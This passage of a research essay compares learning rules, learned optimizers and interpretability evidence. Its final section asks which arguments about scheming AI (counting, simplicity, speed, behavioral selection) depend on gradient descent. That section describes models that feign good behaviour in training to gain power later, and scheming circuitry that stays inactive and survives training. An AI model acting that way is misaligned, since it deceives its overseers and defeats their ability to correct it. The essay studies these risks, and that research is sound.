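As that case suggests, and as the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes, polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is using superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can lead several features to align with the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

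Such accidents should be common. If each of 100 features starts drawn to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron.

The learning rule could matter more here than it does for capacity pressure, because it affects whether features that start out together later separate. These are guesses, but the noise in node perturbation might preserve more of these accidental overlaps, and the competition between neurons in SoftHebb might preserve fewer.

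Sharing could also be common because there are more ways to share neurons than to keep them separate. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, used gradient descent to train small networks to evaluate logical formulas. They found that each feature had a code, a set of neurons that all did the same calculation. For example, to detect that x₃ and x₆ are both true, every neuron in the code computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Different features' codes shared some neurons, so a neuron may fire for the wrong feature, but if the overlap is small, most neurons in the wrong feature's code stay inactive.

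Suppose four features each use four of 32 neurons. Giving each feature its own neurons would take only 16, but in about 98% of the possible assignments at least two features share a neuron. A search that picked assignments at random would therefore nearly always produce overlapping features, even with twice as many neurons as it needed to keep them separate.

This is another volume argument, and it applies to evolution strategies or Guess and Check as much as to gradient descent. If it's the main reason for overlap, replacing backpropagation won't remove it. But the count gives every code equal weight, regardless of how well it works or how easy it is to reach. Overlap causes some interference, which the loss penalizes. Adler and colleagues also found that the structures behind these codes formed gradually during training and became much more common than expected by chance, so gradient descent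 wasn't just drawing weights at random.

### Evolved pictures and their trained copies

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but came from very different searches. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The NEAT algorithm then produced the next generation by changing weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could continue from each other's pictures, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

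Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same calculation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. (They call this SGD, although every step used all the pixels.) The skulls produced by the two networks look identical.

Since the input is a position in the picture, each hidden neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy seemed to have no symmetry until the output layer, and many of its neurons showed patterns that looked nothing like a skull.

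The researchers also tried weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull produced only meaningless distortions. The difference remained when they moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time, so the choice of weights alone doesn't explain it.

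Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained copies a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores a single idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large language models too, and that superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences. But a shortage of neurons can't explain the disorder in the trained skull network, because the evolved solution fits in the same architecture.

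The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of backpropagation. People like symmetrical pictures and may have selected for symmetry long before the skull appeared. The evolved networks also started small and grew, while the trained copy had a fixed size and a fixed target. The target was a picture the evolved network had happened to produce, so it was bound to suit that network.

Kumar and colleagues themselves cite evidence that gradients may not be the cause of tangled features. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT some Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people guiding the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Larger networks are only weak evidence of fractured features, but they suggest that the fixed target matters more than the method of credit assignment. If so, evolution strategies would probably produce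 tangled features too, since they also optimize a fixed objective.

The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. It may have used separate mechanisms for the two cases, but the wrong answer alone doesn't show that, and GPT-4 gets the sum right.

### Replies to the hypothesis

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. They kept NEAT and the growing networks, but the pictures were less varied and less sharp than those people had bred. Human taste therefore seems to have contributed something the algorithm didn't, at least to the pictures themselves.

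Other researchers have found more orderly features with ordinary gradients. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomized its other weights and trained it with Adam, and some of its features became symmetrical. They also started from a densely connected trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining features were more orderly.

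To measure this, Do and colleagues calculated the share of weights they could disturb while an AI model still recognized the picture. Their method scored above zero on all three pictures, while three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights. Scores were higher with optimizers that reached a lower training loss, and lower when the network had too many or too few layers.

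In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original paper, changed the objective instead. They added a second network trained to compress the main network's activations, and penalized the main network when the compression failed. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular features. They also tested a small transformer on modular division, a task where networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones. Combined with weight decay, the penalty cut the steps needed to generalize by a factor of about 12, not counting the training of the second network.

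Gradient descent can find more regular features when the architecture or the objective favours them. Replacing backpropagation while keeping the same architecture and objective might not make the features much more regular.

### How the rule changes features

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, worked out how features change in infinitely wide networks under several learning rules. They described each layer by how similarly it responds to any two inputs. Under gradient descent and feedback alignment, these similarities can adapt to the task. Under feedback alignment, features changed more when the feedback weights started out less correlated with the forward weights.

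Their Hebbian rule changes a hidden weight in proportion to the activities at its two ends and the squared output error. Squaring removes the sign, so the weight changes the same way whether the output is too high or too low. The hidden features therefore reflected the statistics of the inputs, and most learning about the task happened in the last layer, which followed its true gradient.

The results show that networks trained with different learning rules can fit the same data but develop different features. They provide little evidence about superposition, though, because an infinitely wide network has no shortage of neurons.

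Hebbian features may also be more compact. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) trained small networks to classify video clips with sound. For a given amount of information about the right answer, the Hebbian networks generally retained less information about the input than sparse networks trained by backpropagation, though their accuracy was sometimes slightly lower. All the networks received features from pretrained models, so the experiment didn't test whether a Hebbian rule could learn such features from raw data, and a compact code can still have polysemantic neurons.

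Comparing neurons directly can exaggerate the differences between learning rules. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two networks can represent the same features but pack them into neurons differently, so the networks look dissimilar until someone separates the features.

### Comparisons with the visual cortex

If the brain uses a local learning rule, networks trained with such rules might resemble it more closely. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) tested this with small convolutional networks trained with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or a Hebbian rule based on spike timing. It measured whether pairs of images that produced dissimilar activity in a network also did so in brain scans of three people who viewed 720 images.

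The original version, from May 2026, reported that backpropagation reduced the match with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, far more than predictive coding or the spike-timing rule did. A correction in August fixed a software fault that had affected how the predictive coding and spike-timing networks normalized their activations during testing. In the corrected results, predictive coding reduced the correlation with V1 by 0.040, more than the 0.031 reduction from backpropagation.

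This is weak evidence about predictive coding, because training had changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% and hadn't changed the third layer's at all.

Even the decline in V1 similarity may not be real. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the untrained network's advantage over backpropagation vanished when the test images were the same size as the training images. One brightness value per image also matched V1 about as well as the untrained network did. In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the advantage to the choice of how to normalize the scans. When a fitted model predicted brain activity from the networks' features, the network trained by backpropagation did better than the untrained one in two separate datasets.

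The results for LOC, an area that responds to objects, have held up better. In Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding or the spike-timing rule all matched LOC better than untrained networks did. No two learning rules differed measurably in how well their networks matched LOC, although the networks' accuracy on new photographs ranged from 39% to 75%. These comparisons therefore do not reliably rank learning rules by how brain-like their features are.

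### Which interpretability tools would still work

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo superposition. It represents a layer's activations as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. It needs only recorded activations, so it can be applied to a network trained by any rule. Researchers usually train the autoencoder by gradient descent, but this requires gradients only inside the autoencoder.

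Weight sweeps need only forward passes. Adler and colleagues' method reads codes directly from the weights, so it doesn't even need activations. So far, it has worked only on small networks.

Other tools need gradients. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a dictionary of features from activations doesn't directly describe how sensitive a deep network's output is to its input. Gradient-based attribution measures this kind of sensitivity by calculating how much the output would change if an input or activation rose slightly.

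Researchers can compute gradients for a network trained without them, as long as its parts have usable slopes. For example, feedback alignment with a backward weight of −1 left the two-weight network with weights of −2.43 and −0.82. The chain rule still gives a slope of −0.82 for the output with respect to the hidden activation. Where parts lack usable slopes, as with spiking units or rounding to whole numbers, researchers could substitute smooth curves or directly measure the effect of changing an activation.

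Some learning rules raise other problems for these tools. A predictive coding network has one set of activations from its forward pass and another after settling, so researchers must decide which to study. Leutenegger used the settled activations and warns that using the forward-pass ones amounts to studying a different model. If a network keeps learning during use, a sparse autoencoder trained before release could become less accurate as the weights change.

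Some connections in the Dragon Hatchling's working memory each correspond to a single concept, which might make the model easier to interpret. But a different training method can't explain them, since the model was trained with backpropagation.

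## Learned optimizers and discovered learning rules

People designed nearly all the learning rules described so far. A computer can also search for a learning rule by training many networks with different versions of the rule and favouring those that work best. Researchers call this meta-learning.

### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop is ordinary training, except that the update rule has adjustable numbers of its own. If w stands for the network's weights, g for the gradient and θ for the rule's adjustable numbers, each step is

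w ← w − U(g; θ)

where U is the rule. The outer loop runs this training, measures how well it went, and changes θ so that the next run goes better. After many rounds, θ stays fixed and people can use the rule to train new networks.

In the simplest case, U is θ·g, so the outer loop only has to find a learning rate. In the two-weight network, starting from 0.5 and 2, the loss after one step is ½(1 − 4.25θ − θ²)², which reaches its minimum of zero at θ ≈ 0.22. But if the weights start at 0.1 and 3, the same learning rate raises the loss from 1.45 to 1.56, so a useful outer loop needs a wide range of tasks.

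Most learned optimizers still get the gradient g from backpropagation, so they replace the optimizer but not the method of credit assignment. Training the optimizer in the outer loop also requires estimating how its parameters θ affect the result of the inner run. Backpropagation can calculate this by treating the whole inner run as one very deep network, but in long runs a tiny change in θ can have a huge effect. Many outer loops therefore use evolution strategies (ES), which smooth out this sensitivity by averaging over random changes to θ.

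### VeLO and its successors

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the largest early attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer. For each weight, a tiny neural network takes statistics about the gradient and outputs a change. A larger network sets the tiny network's weights, using information such as the current loss and how much of the training run is left. The outer loop used evolution strategies and took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips). Its tasks included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers.

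VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. VeLO needed no tuning, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users must specify the number of training steps in advance.

The learned optimizer did much worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on. It also did worse than ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. When it was used to continue training a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately spiked, probably because every run in the outer loop had started from random weights. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated ant learned only to stand still.

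In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) got a learned rule to transfer much further with only 4.5 GPU-hours in the outer loop. They trained it on four tasks, all of which involved classifying images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The rule then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in those tasks, and beat both AdamW and VeLO. It also roughly matched AdamW on Atari games.

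Part of Celo2's improvement came from learning only the pattern of each update and leaving the step size to the user, because learned schedules had transferred badly. Celo2 also borrows Muon's method of evening out updates and uses AdamW for some weights. On a language model with 124 million weights, the best version of Celo2 practically tied with Muon, reaching a loss of 3.3559 against Muon's 3.3564.

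Two later papers report similar transfer. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved Celo2 enough to beat tuned AdamW on every task, but Muon still had the lowest loss on language. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was trained on 160-step tasks and kept working for 250,000 steps. It matched Adam on BERT-Base when Adam trained the embeddings and output layer.

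### Rules written as programs

A learned rule can also be a short program, which is much easier to read than a neural network. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started from the code for AdamW and used an evolutionary search to insert, delete and change lines. Starting from a good program mattered a lot, since the best of 2 million randomly generated programs was still significantly worse than AdamW.

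After some simplification by hand, the search produced Lion. With m as a running average of past gradients, Lion does this at each step:

1. Calculate c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g.
2. Move each weight by the learning rate in the direction opposite to the sign of c.
3. Update the average, m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g.

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, so it would reach a different solution from gradient descent in the two-weight network.

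Lion raised the accuracy of some image models on ImageNet by up to 2% and cut the computation for training some image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. Google also used it in a system that predicts clicks on search ads. It did about as well as Adam or better on language models, but on some large datasets the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Language models can now search for new optimizers. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used four language-model agents to suggest ideas, turn them into programs, test the programs and review the results. The agents wrote in a restricted language, so a compiler could reject invalid rules before any training. Their best rule, RS-MR, resembles the Muon optimizer but first evens out the rows of each weight matrix, then shrinks the update for any block of weights where the update disagrees with recent gradients.

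The main test was a language model with 1.1 billion weights:

| Optimizer | Loss on new text, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 |
| Muon | 0.803 |
| AdamW | 0.898 |
| Lion | 0.920 |
| SGD with momentum | 1.149 |

RS-MR beat Muon by 0.57% and was ahead at every checkpoint. However, Li and colleagues chose it partly for its performance in this kind of long run, so the margin may slightly overstate its advantage. The run was also short for a model of this size, at about three tokens per weight. AdamW still trained the embeddings and other weights outside the main matrices. Lion did poorly here, which suggests that a discovered rule's early successes may not fully carry over.

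### Reinforcement learning rules

In reinforcement learning, people usually decide what a network should predict, such as its future reward, and write a loss that improves both the predictions and the actions. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an outer loop had already learned both what to predict and how to learn from it. DiscoRL does this on a much larger scale. Its "meta-network" calculates the loss from an agent's rewards and predictions, according to *disco rl*, the project page for the *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025). Some of those predictions have no meaning at the start. The agents learn by gradient descent on this loss, and the outer loop uses gradients too, so DiscoRL still relies on backpropagation in both loops.

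Oh and colleagues trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and it also worked on two other collections of games. They added those collections to the training for Disco103 and tested both versions on three further games. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules, and that it improved with more numerous and varied training games. Some of the predictions that the search produced anticipated large rewards or how random the agent's future choices would be. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, the search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

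### Learning a rule for random feedback

Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, came closer to replacing backpropagation in the inner loop. They trained a five-layer network to sort handwritten characters into five categories using 250 examples, shown one at a time. Backpropagation reached about 70% accuracy, while feedback alignment reached about 25%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

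They kept the random feedback and let the outer loop combine ten possible terms in the update, with a penalty that pushed unneeded terms to zero. Three survived, and together they came close to backpropagation's accuracy:

- The ordinary feedback alignment update.
- The product of the errors at a connection's two ends.
- Oja's rule.

The second term speeds up alignment. In the two-weight network, if e is the output's shortfall and B is the backward weight, the error at the hidden unit is B·e. The product of the two errors is B·e², which always has the sign of B. So when B is −1, this term starts pushing w2 towards a negative value immediately, whereas under ordinary feedback alignment this happens only after w1 changes sign. Oja's rule barely improves alignment, but it helps the early layers extract useful features without relying on the error.

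The learned rule also beat feedback alignment on ordinary digits, but that test used the same small architecture. The rule replaced backpropagation only in the inner loop, since the outer loop found it by backpropagating through the whole inner run. VeLO does the reverse, using backpropagation in the inner loop and evolution strategies in the outer one.

### Reading a learned optimizer

A rule stored in a neural network is harder to interpret than one with three terms. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) studied optimizers trained on four small tasks, from fitting a straight-line relationship to recognizing digits. Each optimizer was a recurrent network whose only input was the gradient. The researchers held its internal state fixed and plotted the weight change it would make for each possible gradient.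 The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate.

Many of the mechanisms found in the learned optimizers were familiar. The optimizers had learned momentum, which keeps weights moving in the direction of recent updates, and in some cases the amount of momentum exactly matched the best hand-tuned value. The size of their updates leveled off for large gradients, a soft version of the clipping engineers use to stop one extreme gradient from ruining a run. The optimizers had also learned to change the learning rate over time and adapt it to the gradients.

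VeLO is much larger, so Metz and colleagues mostly studied its behaviour rather than its internal workings. Its steps grew quickly at first and then slowly shrank, although nobody had programmed a schedule into it. Step sizes for different parts of one network could differ by a factor of up to a million, far more than with any hand-designed optimizer they examined.

These findings are reassuring about how the rules work, but they show little about which solutions the rules tend to produce. Adam's mechanism has been public for years, but researchers still needed experiments to find out how its solutions differ from SGD's.

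### Preferences nobody chose

The outer loop keeps whatever improves its score on the tasks and time horizon it uses. Suppose a weight starts 10 away from its best value, the true slope equals the remaining distance, and each measured slope includes random noise with a variance of 10. If the outer loop scores the rule after one step, the best learning rate is 0.91, which cuts the average squared error from 100 to 9.1. If it scores the rule after 50 steps, the best rate is about 0.07, which cuts the error to 0.43. A learning rate of 0.91 would still leave an error of 8.3 after 50 steps, because each update adds too much noise to the weight.

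Real searches may have a similar bias. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a discovered rule that responds to recent gradients more strongly than Adam does, possibly because the search used runs of only 500 steps. The choice of score also matters. Maheswaranathan and colleagues scored the average loss over the whole run, which rewards fast early progress. In their straight-line task, ordinary momentum was still lowering the loss late in training, but the learned optimizer had a lower average loss because it started faster. VeLO was scored only on its final loss, so its loss can plateau or even rise partway through training.

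A rule can also overfit its training tasks. Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw programs improve on the small tasks used in the search while getting worse on larger ones. In half of 50 searches, this happened early.

A learned optimizer's most worrying biases would be toward certain kinds of solution. VeLO's outer loop measured training loss, which doesn't directly reward generalization. Scoring the networks on new examples would help, unless those examples contain the same misleading shortcuts as the training data. A score based only on the current task would also miss side effects, such as the differences in forgetting that Pascanu and colleagues found between optimizers.

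The outer loop may be able to change things that even its designers don't know about. In *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases*, Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system that learns starting weights, an optimizer and a loss function. They point out that it also implicitly learns a separate learning rate for each layer, and that a learned loss that changes at every step can include a schedule.

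The learning rule Disco103 may have an unchosen preference. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, and finds that the two respond differently when an agent's partners are adapting. Tuning the learning rate and the amount of exploration hardly changed Disco103's scores, so the paper attributes the difference to the rule itself. The search covered only nine combinations of settings, but poor default settings still seem an unlikely explanation.

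None of this requires the rule to have goals. Whether training can produce mesa-optimization, in which a network searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, is a separate question.

### A possible set of tests

Researchers could look for some of these preferences before using a learned rule on a large model. One approach would be to train the same small networks with the learned rule, SGD, Adam and Muon, using the same starting weights and data order, and compare them at equal training loss. Earlier experiments already supply suitable measures:

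| Property | Test | Known result for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Train on digits with a colour cue and count how often the network agrees with a linear model | Vasudeva and colleagues: 95.5% under SGD, 84% under Adam |
| Seed variance | Repeat training with new seeds and compare predictions, especially on unfamiliar inputs | Cortesi and colleagues: changing the optimizer usually mattered more than changing the seed |
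| Robustness to weight noise | Score 1,000 noisy copies of each trained network | Lehman and colleagues: ES networks kept more of their performance than TRPO networks |

The noise should be proportional to the size of the weights, unlike in the original experiment. Each test should also include runs much shorter and much longer than the inner runs in the outer loop, to expose a bias towards one horizon. Because searches vary so much, it would help to repeat the outer loop several times and test every rule it produces. A preference that appears in all the rules probably comes from the tasks or the score, while one that appears in only one rule may be an accident of that search.

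Adding these measures to the outer loop's score would make it search for rules with good biases. Some tests should stay out of the score, however, because the search could find rules that do well on the scored tests without having the property those tests were meant to measure.

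## Which arguments about scheming and inner alignment presuppose gradient descent

The most dangerous unintended bias a learning rule could have would be a bias toward scheming models. Carlsmith (*Scheming AIs*, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that tries to do well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance of getting one at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat more capable than people, has coherent goals and understands that it is in training.

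Most arguments about scheming mention gradient descent, but some would apply to any process that selects models by their scores. Others depend on gradient descent changing a model in small steps along the local slope of the loss.

### Models that search for answers

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for outputs that do well on an objective of its own. The base objective is what training rewards. The two objectives could differ for the following reasons:

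1. Training selects models that score well on the base objective.
2. On varied tasks, a model that plans can score better than one that memorizes an answer for each situation.
3. Several objectives can agree on all the training data, so a high score doesn't reveal which one a model has.

Training may therefore produce a capable planner with the wrong objective.

Only premise 1 concerns the training method, and it doesn't require gradients. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as a risk whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only predicts the next word. But the best-known example of mesa-optimization is biological evolution, which doesn't compute gradients. It selected humans for leaving offspring and produced people who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. The argument should also apply to gradient estimators and pseudo-gradients if they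 can train a network that plans.

A network trained on local objectives may have no base objective as a whole. Planning within a single forward pass might require one layer to propose options and a later layer to compare them. Proposing options doesn't help the earlier layer predict the answer, so a layer trained greedily may never learn to do it. This obstacle disappears if each objective covers a large block of layers. It also matters less for a language model that reasons in writing, since the model can spread its planning over many tokens.

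*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an analogy between evolution and current training methods to argue that AIs would have preferences very unlike ours. Evolution strategies (ES) resemble biological evolution only in limited ways, so training with ES may not strengthen the analogy much. ES discards all its offspring and follows an estimated gradient. It also changes the network directly, whereas evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn their values.

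### Counting the schemers

Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows the Bible because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he cares about doing what the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell. All three behave well, but there are many more possible Pascals, since a Pascal can care about almost anything. Carlsmith sets out the argument roughly like this:

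1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to play along.
3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
4. Training is about equally likely to pick any one of the high-reward models.

The conclusion is that training will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't fully accept premise 4, the one about training, because schemers and other models differ in ways that might affect which one training selects. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer make scheming worth taking seriously unless there is a strong reason to expect something else.

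Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that counting arguments would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong, yet the network generalized. Wider networks can represent even more of these bad functions, but they usually generalize better. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. They think scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance of arising spontaneously.

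The best reply is that they counted functions when they should have counted settings of the weights. In the comments on their essay, Steven Byrnes, following a point by Hubinger, argues that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, as in the volume explanation of simplicity bias, so counting settings predicts that networks will often generalize.

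This reply justifies counting as a method, but it doesn't show that schemers are more likely than non-schemers. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals for every acceptable one, and each goal takes up the same volume of weight settings. Schemers are then 1,000 times as likely. But if the reasoning needed for scheming fixes another 15 yes-or-no choices in the weights, each schemer's volume shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and non-schemers become about 33 times as likely as schemers.

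Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the probabilities, and gave an example in which training produced the intended goal fairly easily. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right edge, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless stranger goals would also have fit the new data. Byrnes's answer is that an agent this simple couldn't scheme. For a model that can, every long-term goal fits the training data, so extra examples don't rule any of them out.

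Carlsmith adds that counting arguments often ignore how strongly training selects among models. If schemers outnumbered other models by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, but each step of gradient descent could halve the options, 100 steps could overcome the imbalance. This selection helps only if something in training favours non-schemers.

None of this requires gradient descent. Premise 4 fits the random draws of Guess and Check best. ES may fit the premise better than gradient descent does, because its noise moves the weights along directions that don't affect the score. If several long-term goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the weights that produce them differ along such directions. Training with pseudo-gradients keeps whatever part of the prior comes from the architecture.

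The counting argument is hardest to apply to local objectives. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, it holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. A greedily trained layer tends to learn features that predict the answer by themselves, which might be such a reason. An unsupervised Hebbian rule doesn't select for reward at all, so counting high-reward models does little to predict what it will produce.

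Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network would store its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. They argue that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained parts, so one goal couldn't simply be swapped for another. Their evidence comes from end-to-end training and may not carry over to networks trained in blocks. But those blocks divide a network by depth, which is no particular reason to expect it to store goals separately.

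### The simplest goal

Hubinger also argues from simplicity, by which he means the length of the program needed to write down what the network does:

1. A capable model consists of a world model, a way of planning and a goal, and schemers and non-schemers need the same world model and way of planning.
2. A non-schemer's goal has to match a complicated training objective, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available.
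3. Training favours simpler models among those that score equally well.

If all three premises hold, training favours schemers, and the advantage grows with the complexity of the objective.

Carlsmith thinks the advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal is tiny. A schemer also has to understand honesty, reward and human wishes to imitate a well-behaved model, so it saves only on the weights that specify which concept is its goal. If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 weights in a model with a trillion. He also points out that a strong preference for simple goals would have odd results. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen if that were the simplest long-term goal.

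Other measures of simplicity could favour non-schemers. Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes, whereas a schemer must suddenly change its behaviour in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement.

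Premise 3 is about as plausible for gradient estimators as for backpropagation with the same optimizer. Even with backpropagation, Muon and Adam can lead to less simple solutions than SGD, so the optimizer may matter more than the source of the gradient. Pseudo-gradients preserve the part of the simplicity bias that comes from the architecture. A local classification loss favours linear boundaries rather than short programs, so the simplicity argument would need a new premise for a layer trained with one.

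### The cost of extra reasoning

The speed argument points the other way:

1. A schemer has to work out that it should play along, and keep checking whether it could safely stop.
2. This takes computation that another model could spend on the task.
3. Training favours models that use their computation well.

So training favours non-schemers.

Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a network can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1% of the available steps. By his more generous estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. He therefore thinks speed matters more than simplicity, though both effects may be too small to influence training.

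Whether training responds to a 0.1% cost depends partly on the learning rule. Suppose ES standardizes its scores, and the noise along one direction in the space of weights has a correlation of r with them. Over T updates with N copies each, the useful movement along that direction is proportional to T·r, and the random movement to √(T/N). The useful part is larger only if

r > 1/√(TN).

With 30 copies and 300 updates, as in some of Hoy and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, r must exceed about 0.01. A change that reduced a model's computation by 0.1% would probably fall below that threshold, though longer runs and larger populations would lower it. Gradient descent is also noisy, but it doesn't have to find useful directions by trial, so the speed argument is probably weaker under ES.

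Pseudo-gradients should also discourage the extra reasoning that scheming requires if they follow the gradient closely enough. Layer-wise objectives might discourage scheming more strongly than backpropagation does, because the early steps of that reasoning don't improve the predictions of the layers that carry them out. But the same pressure would discourage useful planning, and it wouldn't apply to reasoning that the model writes out.

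### Selection on behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these arguments. It assumes that a pattern of thinking gains influence over a model if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. It identifies three types of motivation that could do this about equally well: pursuing reward or something close to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour. Counting, simplicity and speed then help determine which one training produces.

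Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the same three types. Mallen and Shlegeris assume SGD in their account of how rewarded patterns gain influence, but the account would also hold for any other rule that reinforces whatever caused the reward. In a single ES update, a useless pattern can gain influence just because it was present in a copy that scored well. Averaging over many copies removes most of this effect.

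The optimizer could also affect whether a model learns a patchwork of motives or a single general one. According to a comment on *Physics of RL* (2026), that work formalizes why reinforcement learning on varied tasks might favour general motives if what the model learns on one task carries over to others. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments on small networks, SGD favoured shared solutions more than Muon did. If motives behave like those solutions, which is a big assumption, an optimizer like Muon would make a patchwork more likely and both reward-seeking and scheming less likely.

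### Machinery that training might remove

Another argument for optimism is that gradient descent would dismantle a schemer:

1. Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the loss.
2. The machinery for scheming uses capacity without improving performance.
3. Training will therefore shrink that machinery or put it to better use.

Carlsmith describes a scenario in which training gradually turns a schemer into a model that simply seeks reward. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that does nothing in training but earn reward might lose its other tendencies through disuse.

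The argument is weaker for machinery that stays inactive during training. Suppose a ReLU unit switches on only in a situation that never occurs in training. Its output is zero throughout training, so the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero, and plain gradient descent doesn't change them. Weight decay would shrink them. If it removed 0.01% of each weight per step, about 37% would remain after 10,000 steps. Gradient descent can also affect the unit indirectly by changing the layers that feed into it.

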